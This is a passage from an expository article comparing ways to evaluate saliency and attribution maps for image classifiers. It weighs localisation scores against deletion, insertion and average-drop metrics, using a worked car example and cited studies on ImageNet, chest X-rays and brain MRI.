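For insertion, the researcher instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the highest-ranked pixels first and again measures the area under the curve, where higher is now better. If the six-region photograph starts out empty instead of blurred, insertion gives 0.69 for Map A and 0.75 for Map B. These are exactly 1 minus the deletion scores, because the effects of the regions add up in this model. The two metrics can disagree in a real network. Suppose either the road or the car body is enough for the network to give a high score. Restoring either one raises the network's score at once, but under deletion the score stays high until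 both are gone.

"Deletion" doesn't always refer to the same test. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least relevant pixels first, so a good map keeps the probability high and a larger area is better. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, also remove the least relevant parts first. They point out that this version carries the same information as insertion if the replacement is the same, since both tests then go through the same pictures in opposite directions.

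Møller and colleagues also note that for a single ranking to be best at every step, the best set of n parts must always lie inside the best set of n + 1 parts. The six-region model meets this condition. A model would fail it if the road were the strongest single region but the body and wheels together beat any pair that included the road. A ranking that began with the road would then be best at the first step but not at the second, so the highest-scoring ranking would be a compromise between steps.

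Each point on the curve requires one run of the model. Removing a photograph's 50,176 pixels one by one would take 50,177 runs, so Petsiuk and colleagues remove N at a time. Møller and colleagues instead evaluate the curve at randomly chosen steps and prove a limit on the error. For outputs between 0 and 1, their formula implies that about 740 random steps are enough to come within 0.05 of the exact area with 95% probability, whatever the size of the image. They use this approximation to train a second network that produces maps with a high insertion score. This training needs only unlabelled images, whereas training for a high localisation score would require annotated ones. However, a method trained for the test should do well on it, so its insertion score is weaker evidence than that of a method trained without it.

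The output can be something other than a class score. Object detectors return boxes with class names, and *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) measures how similar the detector's output on the altered image is to the detection being explained. The reference box comes from the detector itself, so the test also works for wrong detections. For networks without classes, Møller and colleagues compare the internal representations of the original and altered inputs.

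### The RISE experiments

RISE is an attribution method that runs the network on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image, then averages the masks, weighting each by the score the network gave that copy. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for the classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. They compared RISE with Grad-CAM, a sliding window and LIME on ImageNet's validation images. The sliding window hides one square of 64 by 64 pixels at a time, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on variations of the image. All the maps explained the network's top predicted class.

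| Method | ResNet50, deletion | ResNet50, insertion | VGG16, deletion | VGG16, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE scores best in every column, but its narrowest lead, over LIME on deletion with VGG16, is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of its score over three runs (0.0025). RISE also blackens pixels to make its maps, as the deletion metric does to test them, and Covert and colleagues later found that such a match can favour a method.

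The ImageNet classification dataset has no masks or other location annotations, so Petsiuk and colleagues say that only automatic metrics were possible. But a localisation score was also available, at least in principle, because Zhang and colleagues had already used the boxes from ImageNet's localisation task in 2016.

They did use annotations on two other datasets, where they ran the Pointing Game with networks that Zhang and colleagues had trained. The table gives the percentage of hits for RISE and the methods that scored closest to it.

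| Method | VGG16, VOC07 | VGG16, COCO | ResNet50, VOC07 | ResNet50, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | – | – | 90.6 | 58.4 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 80.0 | 49.6 | 89.2 | 57.4 |
| RISE | 87.3 | 50.7 | 88.9 | 55.6 |

RISE ranks first with VGG16, to which CAM does not apply, but third with ResNet50. The experiments can't show that the two kinds of metric disagree about RISE, because it is the only method in both comparisons and the images differ.

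### Average drop and average increase

Deletion and insertion need many runs per image. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which introduced the attribution method of that name, needs two. It multiplies the image by the map, so that pixels with high values stay visible and pixels with low values go dark, and runs the model on the result. Let Yᵢ be the model's score for its predicted class on the full image i, and Oᵢ the score for the same class on the darkened image. For N images,

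average drop = (100 / N) × sum of max(0, Yᵢ − Oᵢ) / Yᵢ

average increase = (100 / N) × number of images with Oᵢ > Yᵢ

The printed formula for average drop omits the division by N, but the paper's text describes an average. A fall in confidence from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as a 50% drop. Average increase covers cases where hiding the background makes the model more confident, for instance because it was distracting. A low average drop and a high average increase are good.

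This can be applied to the six-region photograph if the model's formula accepts fractions for darkened regions and each map is scaled so that its highest value is 1. Map A leaves the body fully visible, the wheels at 0.6, and the road and tree at 0.2. The score falls from 0.95 to 0.53, a drop of 44%. Map B leaves the road fully visible and the body at 0.75, and the score falls only to 0.74, a drop of 22%. Darkening cannot raise the "car" score, because no region lowers it when visible.

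On ImageNet's validation images, Grad-CAM++ had an average drop of 36.8% and an average increase of 17.1%, compared with 46.6% and 13.4% for Grad-CAM. On PASCAL VOC 2007, Grad-CAM++ again had the lower drop, but Grad-CAM had the higher increase, 21.4% to 19.0%. LRP, RISE and Grad-CAM++ all did well on metrics that their own developers had proposed. Excitation backprop also did well on its developers' metric, the Pointing Game, so this pattern isn't limited to removal-based metrics. Results from independent researchers deserve more weight.

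A map that explains nothing can get a perfect average drop. If its value is 1 everywhere, it leaves the image unchanged and the drop is zero. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, demonstrated this with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except at the top-left pixel, where it is 0. They tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. With VGG16, its average drop was 0.15%, compared with 26.1% for the best real method, Score-CAM. Its average increase was 45.5%, compared with Score-CAM's 24.8%, because changing even one pixel often raises the model's score slightly. Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both measures with all six networks they tried, but in their figures Score-CAM had the higher average increase with two of them, ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101.

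Deletion distinguished Fake-CAM from the real methods much more reliably. Fake-CAM's deletion score with VGG16 was 32.9%, about three times as high as theirs, because almost all its pixels tie, which makes their order arbitrary. Insertion was less reliable, since Fake-CAM scored 35.7% with VGG16, well above Grad-CAM's 19.6%.

To close the loophole, Poppi and colleagues combine average drop with two other quantities. Complexity is the size of the map's values, so it is high for a map that highlights everything. Coherency is the correlation between the original map and a new map for the darkened image. With all three as fractions between 0 and 1, the combined score is

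ADCC = 3 / [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop)]

This is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero if any of its parts is. Fake-CAM's complexity is almost 1, and its ADCC is 0.01%, compared with 81.7% for Score-CAM with VGG16. The correction requires a second map for each image but still no annotations.

### When class labels come back in

All these metrics work without class labels as long as the map explains the class that the model predicted. If the map explains the true class instead, the researcher needs the label to know which score to follow. The choice makes no difference when the model is right. If the model mistakes a van for a boat, deletion measured on the "boat" score tests whether the map highlights what misled the model, while deletion measured on the "van" score tests whether it highlights what little evidence for a van the model detected.

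A removal test may also need labels to compute the output it records. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) removes between 10% and 90% of the pixels from ImageNet's validation images, starting with either the most relevant (positive perturbation) or the least relevant (negative perturbation). It then tracks accuracy, the share of images for which the model's top class is the true one. This requires a label for every image, even if the maps explain the predicted classes. In the positive test, where a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better, the paper's method scored 17.0% with maps for the predicted classes and 16.0% with maps for the true ones, while Grad-CAM scored 34.1% and 33.6%. The choice of class therefore mattered far less than the choice of method. *LeGrad* (2024) describes the same two versions of the test. *Learning to Explain* (2023) avoids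 labels by checking when the model's top class changes from its original prediction.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* uses labels only to select images that the model classified correctly. It removes pixels at 128 levels, up to 90% of the image, and tracks the target class's probability. Covert and colleagues compute insertion and deletion on the model's loss, a measure of its error, which here depends on the true class. This reverses the direction of both scores. For example, removing important parts raises the loss, so a high deletion score is good.

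These variants still need much less annotation than a localisation score does, because a dataset for training classifiers already has class labels. For a removal-based metric, "without annotations" therefore usually means without location annotations.

### What each metric requires

Removal-based metrics work on any image the model accepts, including a new photo taken by the user, so researchers can use them on datasets without annotations. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compares attribution methods on three datasets with two classifiers each. It reports deletion and insertion scores for all six combinations but localisation scores for only four, because one dataset, Flowers-102, has no masks.

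Sarpong and Commey list what common metrics need beyond the map and the model. For deletion and insertion, they list only a baseline, which is the content that replaces the removed parts. The table below separates each metric's needs into labels, location annotations and computing. It also includes remove and retrain (ROAR), which trains a new model on images without their top-ranked parts and measures its accuracy, and two text metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measure the change in output after removing the top-ranked words and after keeping only those words, respectively. Model runs are counted per image or text and exclude any needed to make the map.

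| Metric | Model runs | Class labels | Location annotations | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game | none | yes, to match the map with an object | box or mask | no |
| Energy score, rank accuracy, top-k intersection | none | yes, to match the map with an object | box or mask | no |
| IoU | none | yes, to match the map with an object | box or mask, and more of them to tune the threshold | no |
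| Overlap with a rationale | none | yes, the rationale supports a label | marked text | no |
| AOPC | 1,001 in the 2015 experiments | only for the true class | none | no |
| Deletion, insertion | one per step, plus one | only for the true class or the loss | none | no |
| Average drop, average increase | 2 | only for the true class | none | no |
| ADCC | 2, plus a second map | only for the true class | none | no |
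| Positive and negative perturbation, by accuracy | one per removal level | yes | none | no |
| Comprehensiveness, sufficiency | 3 for one removal size | only for the true class | none | no |
| ROAR | one per test image and removal level | yes | none | yes, for each removal level |

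## What it means when the two kinds of score disagree

For the six-region photograph, Map A did better on most of the localisation scores, while Map B had the better deletion score, 0.25 against 0.31. Both results are calculated correctly. They disagree because the annotation covers only the car, but the model also relies heavily on the road.

### Where the object is and what the model used

Samek and colleagues argued in 2015 that a heatmap represents the classifier's view of an image, so it need not match human intuition or focus on the object. The classifier may rely on context or on the absence of something. It may even rely on statistics of the whole image, which have no particular location. In their example, a bicycle's wheels and handlebar usually identify it, but if something hides them in one photograph, the correct map may highlight the cyclist, whom a mask of the bicycle would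 leave out.

Heatmaps also depend on how good the classifier is. Samek and colleagues point out that a random classifier produces random heatmaps. Similarly, a network trained without any 3s can't have learned that the gap on the left of a 3 matters. The localisation score would probably be low in both cases, however good the attribution method is.

Petsiuk and colleagues call localisation "merely a proxy for human explanation", since a map that correctly highlights the road scores badly against a box around the car. The same could happen with their example of a classifier that recognises cows by the grass. They also show a photograph of several sheep in which the network ResNet50 detects a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlights a black sheep, and they suggest that the training data contained few black sheep. The map helps to explain the mistake, but it could not earn a good localisation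 score because the photograph contains no cow.

Petsiuk and colleagues conclude that evaluation is fairer to the classifier without people in the loop. But their argument shows only that a low localisation score doesn't prove a map wrong. Annotations could still help determine whether it is.

### Three causes of the same low score

Suppose a map has an energy score of 0.50, so half of its total lies outside the annotation. The map may be bad, it may be a good map of a model that relies on context, or it may be a good map compared with an incomplete annotation. The table gives an invented case of each, using the six regions again. The "car" score starts at 0.95 in all three.

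| Cause | Weights in the model | Map | Annotation | Energy score | "Car" score without the top region outside the annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad map | body 0.60, wheels 0.30 | road 0.40, body 0.30, wheels 0.20, tree 0.10 | body, wheels | 0.50 | 0.95 (road removed) |
| Reliance on context | road 0.40, body 0.30, wheels 0.15, tree 0.05 | Map B | body, wheels | 0.50 | 0.55 (road removed) |
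| Incomplete annotation | body 0.45, wheels 0.45 | body 0.50, wheels 0.50 | body only | 0.50 | 0.50 (wheels removed) |

The energy score can't distinguish these cases, but the last column shows which map is bad, because removing the road makes no difference to that model. That column shows a sharp fall in score both when the model relies on context and when the annotation is incomplete, so someone has to look at the removed region and decide whether it belongs to the car.

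When a map scores poorly against a mask, it can be hard to decide whether the model or the mask is at fault. In the brain scans of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, glioma and meningioma tumours cover a similar number of cells in the network's final grid (2.5 and 3.0 on average), but the median lift of the maps is 1.73 for gliomas and 4.20 for meningiomas. They suggest that the difference comes from the evidence the classifier uses. Meningiomas have sharp edges, so the evidence mostly coincides with the mask. Gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling, and the classifier may use the swelling or the displaced tissue, both outside the mask. A radiologist might well accept swelling as evidence of a tumour, in which case the mask is too narrow and the model isn't doing anything wrong. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues did not test their explanation by altering the tissue around the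 tumours in the scans.

Experts also differ about where a finding ends. In CheXlocalize, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, radiologists drew pixel masks for ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs (*Beyond Diagnosis*, 2025). A separate group of radiologists marked the test images again as a human benchmark. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, compared the two sets of masks on 1,294 findings that both groups had marked. Although the groups had the same instructions, the median benchmark mask had only 68% of the area of its counterpart. An attribution map's energy score would therefore depend on which group's masks the researcher used.

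An older and larger collection, ChestX-ray14, has 984 boxes covering only eight of its fourteen findings. A single radiologist drew each box after seeing the label that software had extracted from the patient's report.

### A change in training that improved localisation

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of score on classifiers that distinguish meningiomas, gliomas and pituitary tumours. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, with tumour masks by experienced radiologists. They divided the data into five parts for testing and kept each patient's slices in the same part.

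One version of the network ResNet-50 was trained in the ordinary way and another with Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC). CGC adds a term to the training objective that rewards the network when its Grad-CAM map changes in step with the image. If the scan is flipped from left to right, for example, the map should flip too. Neither version used the tumour masks in training.

| Measure | Better when | Ordinary training | CGC |
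|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | higher | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing Game | higher | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance mass accuracy | higher | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion | higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion | lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Iterative removal of features | higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Iterative removal of features is a metric that removes patches of similar pixels, here 70 per image, instead of single pixels. It shows no difference between the two networks, while the network trained with CGC scores better on insertion and the one with ordinary training scores better on deletion.

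The localisation gains are larger than the standard deviations across the five parts of the data, which are at most 4.0 points for the Pointing Game and 2.7 for relevance mass accuracy. The changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than their standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.07, so it is safer to say that faithfulness showed no clear change than that it improved on one metric and worsened on the other. For meningiomas alone, the pattern reverses, with insertion worsening from 0.96 to 0.90 and deletion improving from 0.69 to 0.41.

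The two columns also come from different networks, which complicates the comparison. A deletion score depends partly on how quickly a network loses confidence when any pixels are removed, so part of the change could come from the network rather than the map. Scoring a random removal order on each network would help to separate the two effects. Similarly, the Pointing Game score may have risen because the CGC network actually relies more on the tumours.

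The dataset has known shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label but aren't the evidence people intended a network to use. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that tumour type can be predicted from parts of the scan that contain no tumour. The cues include the visible anatomy and the way people selected representative slices. For example, a pituitary tumour sits at the base of the brain, so a slice chosen to show one will tend to contain other recognisable structures. An accuracy of 94% on these scans therefore doesn't establish that a network uses the tumours.

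The pituitary results fit this suspicion but don't confirm it. Both networks classified more than 94% of these tumours correctly, yet their maps peaked inside the tumour in only 7.1% and 12.7% of cases. With ordinary training, pituitary tumours also had the best scores of the three types on deletion (0.07) and iterative removal (0.91). On their own, these scores suggest that the maps highlighted what the network used, even though they missed the tumour. But the insertion score was the lowest of the three (0.43), which suggests that the network rarely classifies an altered scan as pituitary, whichever pixels are missing. The maps also had only about 12 by 12 cells, and pituitary tumours are small.

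Conflicts between removal-based metrics are common elsewhere too. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested 17 attribution methods with 20 metrics, 11 of them meant to measure faithfulness. For each method, they checked whether the faithfulness metrics agreed on its rank more closely than random rankings would. On images, this was true in 44% of cases on average. It was always true for expected gradients and never for occlusion, which hides one region at a time. A conflict between one localisation score and one deletion score is therefore weak evidence about either kind of score, since two faithfulness metrics might also have disagreed.

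### Maps that stay on the object

Object detectors provide a more consistent case. *ODExAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025) compared three attribution methods on two detectors and two datasets. It measured localisation with the Pointing Game and faithfulness with an overall score, insertion minus deletion. Higher scores are better on both.

| Dataset and detector | G-CAME, pointing | G-CAME, overall | D-CLOSE, pointing | D-CLOSE, overall | D-RISE, pointing | D-RISE, overall |
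|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, YOLOX | 94.31% | 0.644 | 87.86% | 0.881 | 86.55% | 0.769 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 96.13% | 0.549 | 88.49% | 0.863 | 84.12% | 0.715 |
| VOC, YOLOX | 93.96% | 0.329 | 81.48% | 0.676 | 79.01% | 0.672 |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 95.13% | 0.250 | 82.94% | 0.655 | 80.11% | 0.577 |

G-CAME has the best Pointing Game result and the worst overall score in every row. The methods' designs probably explain much of this. G-CAME finds the object from the detector's gradients, then applies a bell-shaped weighting that suppresses the background. This keeps the map near the object even if the detector also used the surroundings, which gives G-CAME an advantage in the Pointing Game. D-CLOSE and D-RISE make their maps by hiding random parts of the image and recording how the detection changes. This closely resembles the insertion and deletion tests, so these two methods have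 an advantage on them.

D-CLOSE beats D-RISE on both kinds of score in all four rows, so there is no general trade-off between them. Nguyen and colleagues state that localisation metrics assume the marked region is critical to the model's decision. This assumption seems more reasonable for a detector than for a classifier, since a detector also has to find the object's edges, but context can still influence the class it predicts.

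A map can also stay on the object without depending much on the prediction. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* compares 15 attribution methods and measures how similar each method's map for the correct class is to its map for another class, where 1 means identical. It also reports faithfulness correlation, which is calculated by removing random sets of pixels and correlating the drop in the output with those pixels' total attribution. Guided Grad-CAM had the highest Pointing Game accuracy, 90.9%, but its class similarity was 0.86 and its faithfulness correlation was almost exactly zero. Deconvolution reached 78.5% accuracy with maps that were practically the same for every class. The paper describes such methods as behaving like edge and foreground detectors, which do well because the object is usually in the foreground.

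The two kinds of score agree on the same study's own method, which averages integrated gradients over 16 random-noise baselines. Among the methods that ran on both of the study's networks, this method came first in the Pointing Game (85.1%), deletion, insertion and faithfulness correlation (0.21).

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues detected class-independent maps differently, by replacing the classifier's final layer with random weights. The network can then no longer classify anything, so its maps should change. Maps from LayerCAM, a CAM variant that can use earlier layers, still had a correlation of 0.92 with the originals. LayerCAM had also scored highest of the eight established methods in the Pointing Game on brain scans, at 30.7%, but the researchers consider this weak evidence of a good explanation. Their own multi-scale method scored 43.3% in the Pointing Game and had the best insertion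 score, but its deletion score was worse than that of most of the established methods.

### Chest X-rays with radiologists' marks

Qiu gives perhaps the clearest demonstration that better localisation can make an explanation less faithful. The study multiplied the class activation map (CAM) of a chest X-ray classifier by a second map, which shows how unusual each patch looks compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. The product is called PACE. The second map comes from a separate network, so it contains information that the classifier never had.

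To measure faithfulness, Qiu divided each X-ray into a 16 by 16 grid, replaced one cell at a time with the image's mean value, and recorded the change in the classifier's score. Qiu then correlated these changes with the map. The table shows the results for the DenseNet-121 network on the 984 boxes of ChestX-ray14.

| Map | Boxes found with an IoU of at least 0.1 | Correlation with the effect of hiding each cell |
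|---|---|---|
| CAM | 52.7% | 0.223 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.9% | 0.205 |
| PACE | 63.6% | 0.154 |

The two columns rank the maps in opposite orders. PACE was also the least faithful on two other networks and on CheXlocalize. Qiu concludes that PACE can be used to find abnormalities but does not explain the classifier. However, the correlations are low for all three maps, and their ranking by deletion varied across the networks. PACE's lead in localisation also depends on the rule for turning the map into a box. With either of two other rules, it found fewer boxes than CAM or Grad-CAM.

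Qiu also tested how much of a localisation score comes from position alone, by moving each predicted box elsewhere without changing its size. For an enlarged heart, a box of CAM's size in a fixed position always succeeded at the loosest setting. CAM and Grad-CAM clearly beat the moved boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings. In the same test on CheXlocalize, the benchmark radiologists beat the moved boxes on four to seven of seven or eight findings. Some of a map's agreement with radiologists may therefore come only from the similar layout of all chest X-rays.

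Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, also compared maps with radiologists. They trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on ChestX-ray14, then tested both on that dataset, on X-rays from Stanford and on X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings in the Stanford set, the Grad-CAM map peaked inside the reference mask 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer. The points that radiologists marked as most representative of each finding fell inside the mask 88.8% of the time. *XBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that combine X-rays and text, notes that heatmaps often do worst on small findings.

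The DenseNet-121 result is informative because, in this type of network, the values of the class activation map add up to the class score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map's peak is therefore the cell of the final layer that contributed most to the score. Errors in dividing the score among that layer's cells can't explain the 42.5% of misses. The other possible causes are the network's reliance on context, differences between radiologists' outlines, and the step from a 10 by 10 grid back to pixels, since each cell also receives information from outside its own area.

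### Confident, correct predictions

Researchers could try to avoid the problem by scoring only images that the model classifies correctly and with confidence, since a model that gets the answer right seems more likely to have used the right evidence. Samek and colleagues provide some support for this idea. They evaluated a network at different stages of its training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that its heatmaps' AOPC was correlated with its accuracy. In their experience, heatmaps also become more intuitive as accuracy rises, though they are not guaranteed to match human explanations.

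The six-region photograph would pass such a filter, because the model gives the correct class a score of 0.95. But that score is still 0.50 after the whole car is removed, and Map B does worse than Map A on most localisation scores. The X-rays with a small cross would also pass, because the cross leads the model to the correct answer every time.

Using only correctly classified images does not filter out unfaithful maps either. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* applied this filter, and Guided Grad-CAM still ranked at the top of the Pointing Game.

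When Chapagai and colleagues limited the comparison on the Stanford X-rays to annotated findings that the model detected, the hit rate for DenseNet-121 rose from 54.1% to 68.7%, as would be expected if correct detections rest on the disease itself. The transformer's hit rate fell from 36.8% to 15.1%. Grad-CAM seems to suit that network poorly, since its maps were nearly uniform, so the fall may be due to the maps and not to the evidence the transformer used. Either way, the map did not always peak on a finding that the model had correctly detected.

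The filter also discards the model's errors, which are often what people most want explained. In the photograph of sheep, the explanation was useful because the prediction, "cow", was wrong. A more relevant filter would keep images where hiding the object changes the prediction, since that directly tests whether the model relies on the object.

### What localisation scores are good for

Sometimes the user wants a location. Qiu points out that a doctor who receives a probability without a location can't check it against the image. Qiu recommends PACE to readers who want to find the abnormal region and the class activation map to those who want to know why the classifier made its prediction. Agreement with radiologists directly tests whether a method finds the region. Plausibility matters for explanations too, because a doctor is unlikely to use a map that makes no medical sense, even if it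 is faithful.

Annotations can also expose a model that uses the wrong evidence. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues defend localisation scores on this ground. A low average score over a validation set can reveal a classifier that is accurate only because of context, which its accuracy would not show. The maps must first pass a removal test, as in the study by Bach and colleagues, because a low average might otherwise just come from bad maps.

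Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also suggest reviewing an individual patient's case when most of the map lies far outside the region a clinician would consider relevant. Chapagai and colleagues tested a version of this idea. For each finding a model reported, they calculated the map's lift, with the whole chest as the target. For DenseNet-121, the median lift was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both correct and incorrect findings. Adding lift to measures of the model's confidence never improved the detection of errors by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

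In Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings reported by DenseNet-121 were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest lift reduced it only to 50.3%. On X-rays from the training hospital, selecting by lift raised the error rate slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%. Because lift was measured against the whole chest, it can't detect a model that relies on the wrong part of a lung. Still, the evidence for using maps to catch individual errors is poor, and the case for averages over many images is stronger.

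An annotation can even help to measure faithfulness if the researcher first finds out how much the model relies on the object. In the six-region photograph, removing the car lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.50. That is 0.45 of the total 0.90, or half. A faithful map that satisfies completeness should therefore put half of its total on the car. Map B's energy score is 0.50, exactly as it should be, and Map A's 0.80 is too high. The same annotation and the same energy score now favour the faithful map, because the target is a measured share and not 100%. (The test says nothing about whether a map divides the credit correctly between the body and the wheels.)

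In a real network, the target would be a range instead of a single number, because removing only the car and removing everything except the car can give different shares when the effects of regions aren't additive. If both shares are close to 100%, the usual reading of a localisation score is justified, and a map that misses the object is probably wrong. Some researchers design datasets so that this is true. With ordinary photographs and scans, the researcher has to measure the shares by removal and decide what to put in place of the removed regions.

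## What removal-based metrics need in place of annotations

Most models need every feature to make a prediction, as Covert and colleagues point out, so a researcher who removes a region of an image has to put something else there. A network built for 50,176 pixels, for example, can't run on 40,000. Across 26 explanation methods, they found 14 ways of handling removal, including zeros, blur, content from a generative model and a separately trained model for each set of features. Anyone who scores a map by removal has to choose among such methods too. Removal-based metrics therefore replace the assumption behind localisation scores, that the evidence lies inside the annotation, with the assumption that the model responds to the replacement as it would if the region were missing.

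### When the replacement resembles a road

In the six-region photograph, removing a region has so far meant setting its value in the formula to 0. Suppose the researcher instead paints removed regions grey, and the model responds to a grey patch in the road's position as if half the road were still there. Removing the road then lowers its value from 1 to 0.5, which lowers the model's output by 0.20 instead of 0.40. Grey patches in the other positions still count as 0.

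| Regions painted grey | Map A | Score | Map B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.95 | | 0.95 |
| 1 | car body | 0.65 | road | 0.75 |
| 2 | wheels | 0.50 | car body | 0.45 |
| 3 | road | 0.30 | wheels | 0.30 |
| 4 | tree | 0.25 | tree | 0.25 |
| 5 | sky | 0.25 | sky | 0.25 |
| 6 | sign | 0.25 | sign | 0.25 |
| Area | | 0.425 | | 0.433 |

Lower areas are better, so Map A now ranks above Map B, although the model and both maps are unchanged. With true absence, the areas were 0.31 for Map A and 0.25 for Map B. The insertion ranking also reverses, with scores of 0.775 for Map A and 0.767 for Map B when starting from an all-grey picture.

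In a sense the new result is correct, because attributions are relative to a baseline and the road contributes only 0.20 compared with a grey picture. But someone who asks whether the classifier relies on the road wants to know what it would do if the picture had no road. With a real network, the researcher also has no formula for how the model responds to grey.

Sometimes the purpose of an explanation suggests what should replace the removed values. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) discuss the notices in which US lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed finding these reasons by replacing an applicant's values with those of an approved reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold,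 because the notice should show where the applicant fell short. The bank's illustration used a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of each predictor. For a photograph of a car, the equivalent of a barely approved applicant is harder to identify.

Image researchers have not settled on one replacement. Samek and colleagues used random colours, while Petsiuk and colleagues used black for deletion and blur for insertion. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* uses the average colour of the dataset for both. *FRInGe* (2026) uses a blurred copy of the image for both, averaging over a window about a tenth as wide as the image's shorter side. A wide road blurred this way is still a grey strip at the bottom of the picture. Deletion scores from these papers are not comparable, and Akter and colleagues describe all such scores as conditional on the replacement, the regions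 and the order of removal.

### Images unlike the training data

A photograph with grey holes is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the model's training data. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, note that replaced pixels create sharp contrasts that the model never learned to process. If the "car" score falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar input.

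A model that loses confidence on any damaged image will have good deletion scores and bad insertion scores, whatever the explanation map shows. This may have happened in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which compares nine explanation methods on 200 bird photographs. B-cos ViT, one of several methods that come with their own models, had the second-best deletion score (14.7, where lower is better) and by far the worst insertion score (36.9, where higher is better, against 53.7 for the next worst). The paper does not investigate why.

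Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the effect of the replacement. They used 1,022 breast MRI samples, 116 of them for testing, and a vision transformer that classified each one as no lesion, benign or malignant. They ran deletion in steps of 5% with four kinds of removal. The first two, "black" and "white", used values ten standard deviations below and above the mean, outside the range of the test scans. The third used the darkest value in each scan. The fourth was attention masking. A transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so researchers can block a patch from the network's attention calculations without replacing it.

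The table shows the area under the confidence curve for a random order and four of the methods. Lower is better.

| Map | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

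With black patches, the best map beats the random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does worse than random. The best maps beat random by 0.176 when attention masking is used instead. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the difference to out-of-distribution artefacts and recommend attention masking for transformers.

They also conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the kind of removal, but their deletion results seem to support a weaker claim. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout are the top two in every column. They swap places, but by at most 0.010, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The choice of replacement mainly affected how well the test could distinguish a good map from a random one. The study also covers only one task and one network, which was right on 57% of the test samples.

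The replacement has mattered less elsewhere. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on four architectures and three datasets. They used black pixels by default, then tried blur, uniform noise and other replacements, and report that the trends stayed the same. Part of the difference may be that black is an ordinary colour in photographs, whereas the "black" in the MRI study was far outside the normal range. In both settings, scoring a random order with the same replacement is an easy check.

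### More realistic replacements

To avoid strange pictures, the researcher can try to fill the hole with content from a generative model that plausibly fits the rest of the photograph. Covert and colleagues give a theoretical argument for a version of this approach. They show that the only removal consistent with the standard axioms of probability is to average the output of the model being explained over everything the missing part could have been, weighted by how likely each possibility is given the visible parts.

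Filling in the removed region with a generative model can make important evidence look unimportant. Suppose nine out of ten photographs with a visible car also show a road beneath it. A good generative model will then restore the road nine times out of ten, and removing the road will lower the score by an average of only 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04. That average is a sensible measure of what the road adds to the information in the rest of the picture, but a poor measure of how much the classifier relies on the road, which still has the largest weight in the formula. The results also depend on how well the generative model has learned what photographs look like.

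Another option is to train a model to handle missing regions. Among the methods that Covert and colleagues review, one hides some features while training the original model, and others train a surrogate model to reproduce the original's output from incomplete inputs. Hiding features during training doesn't help test maps of an existing classifier. A surrogate can be trained later, but the test then uses the surrogate instead of the original model.

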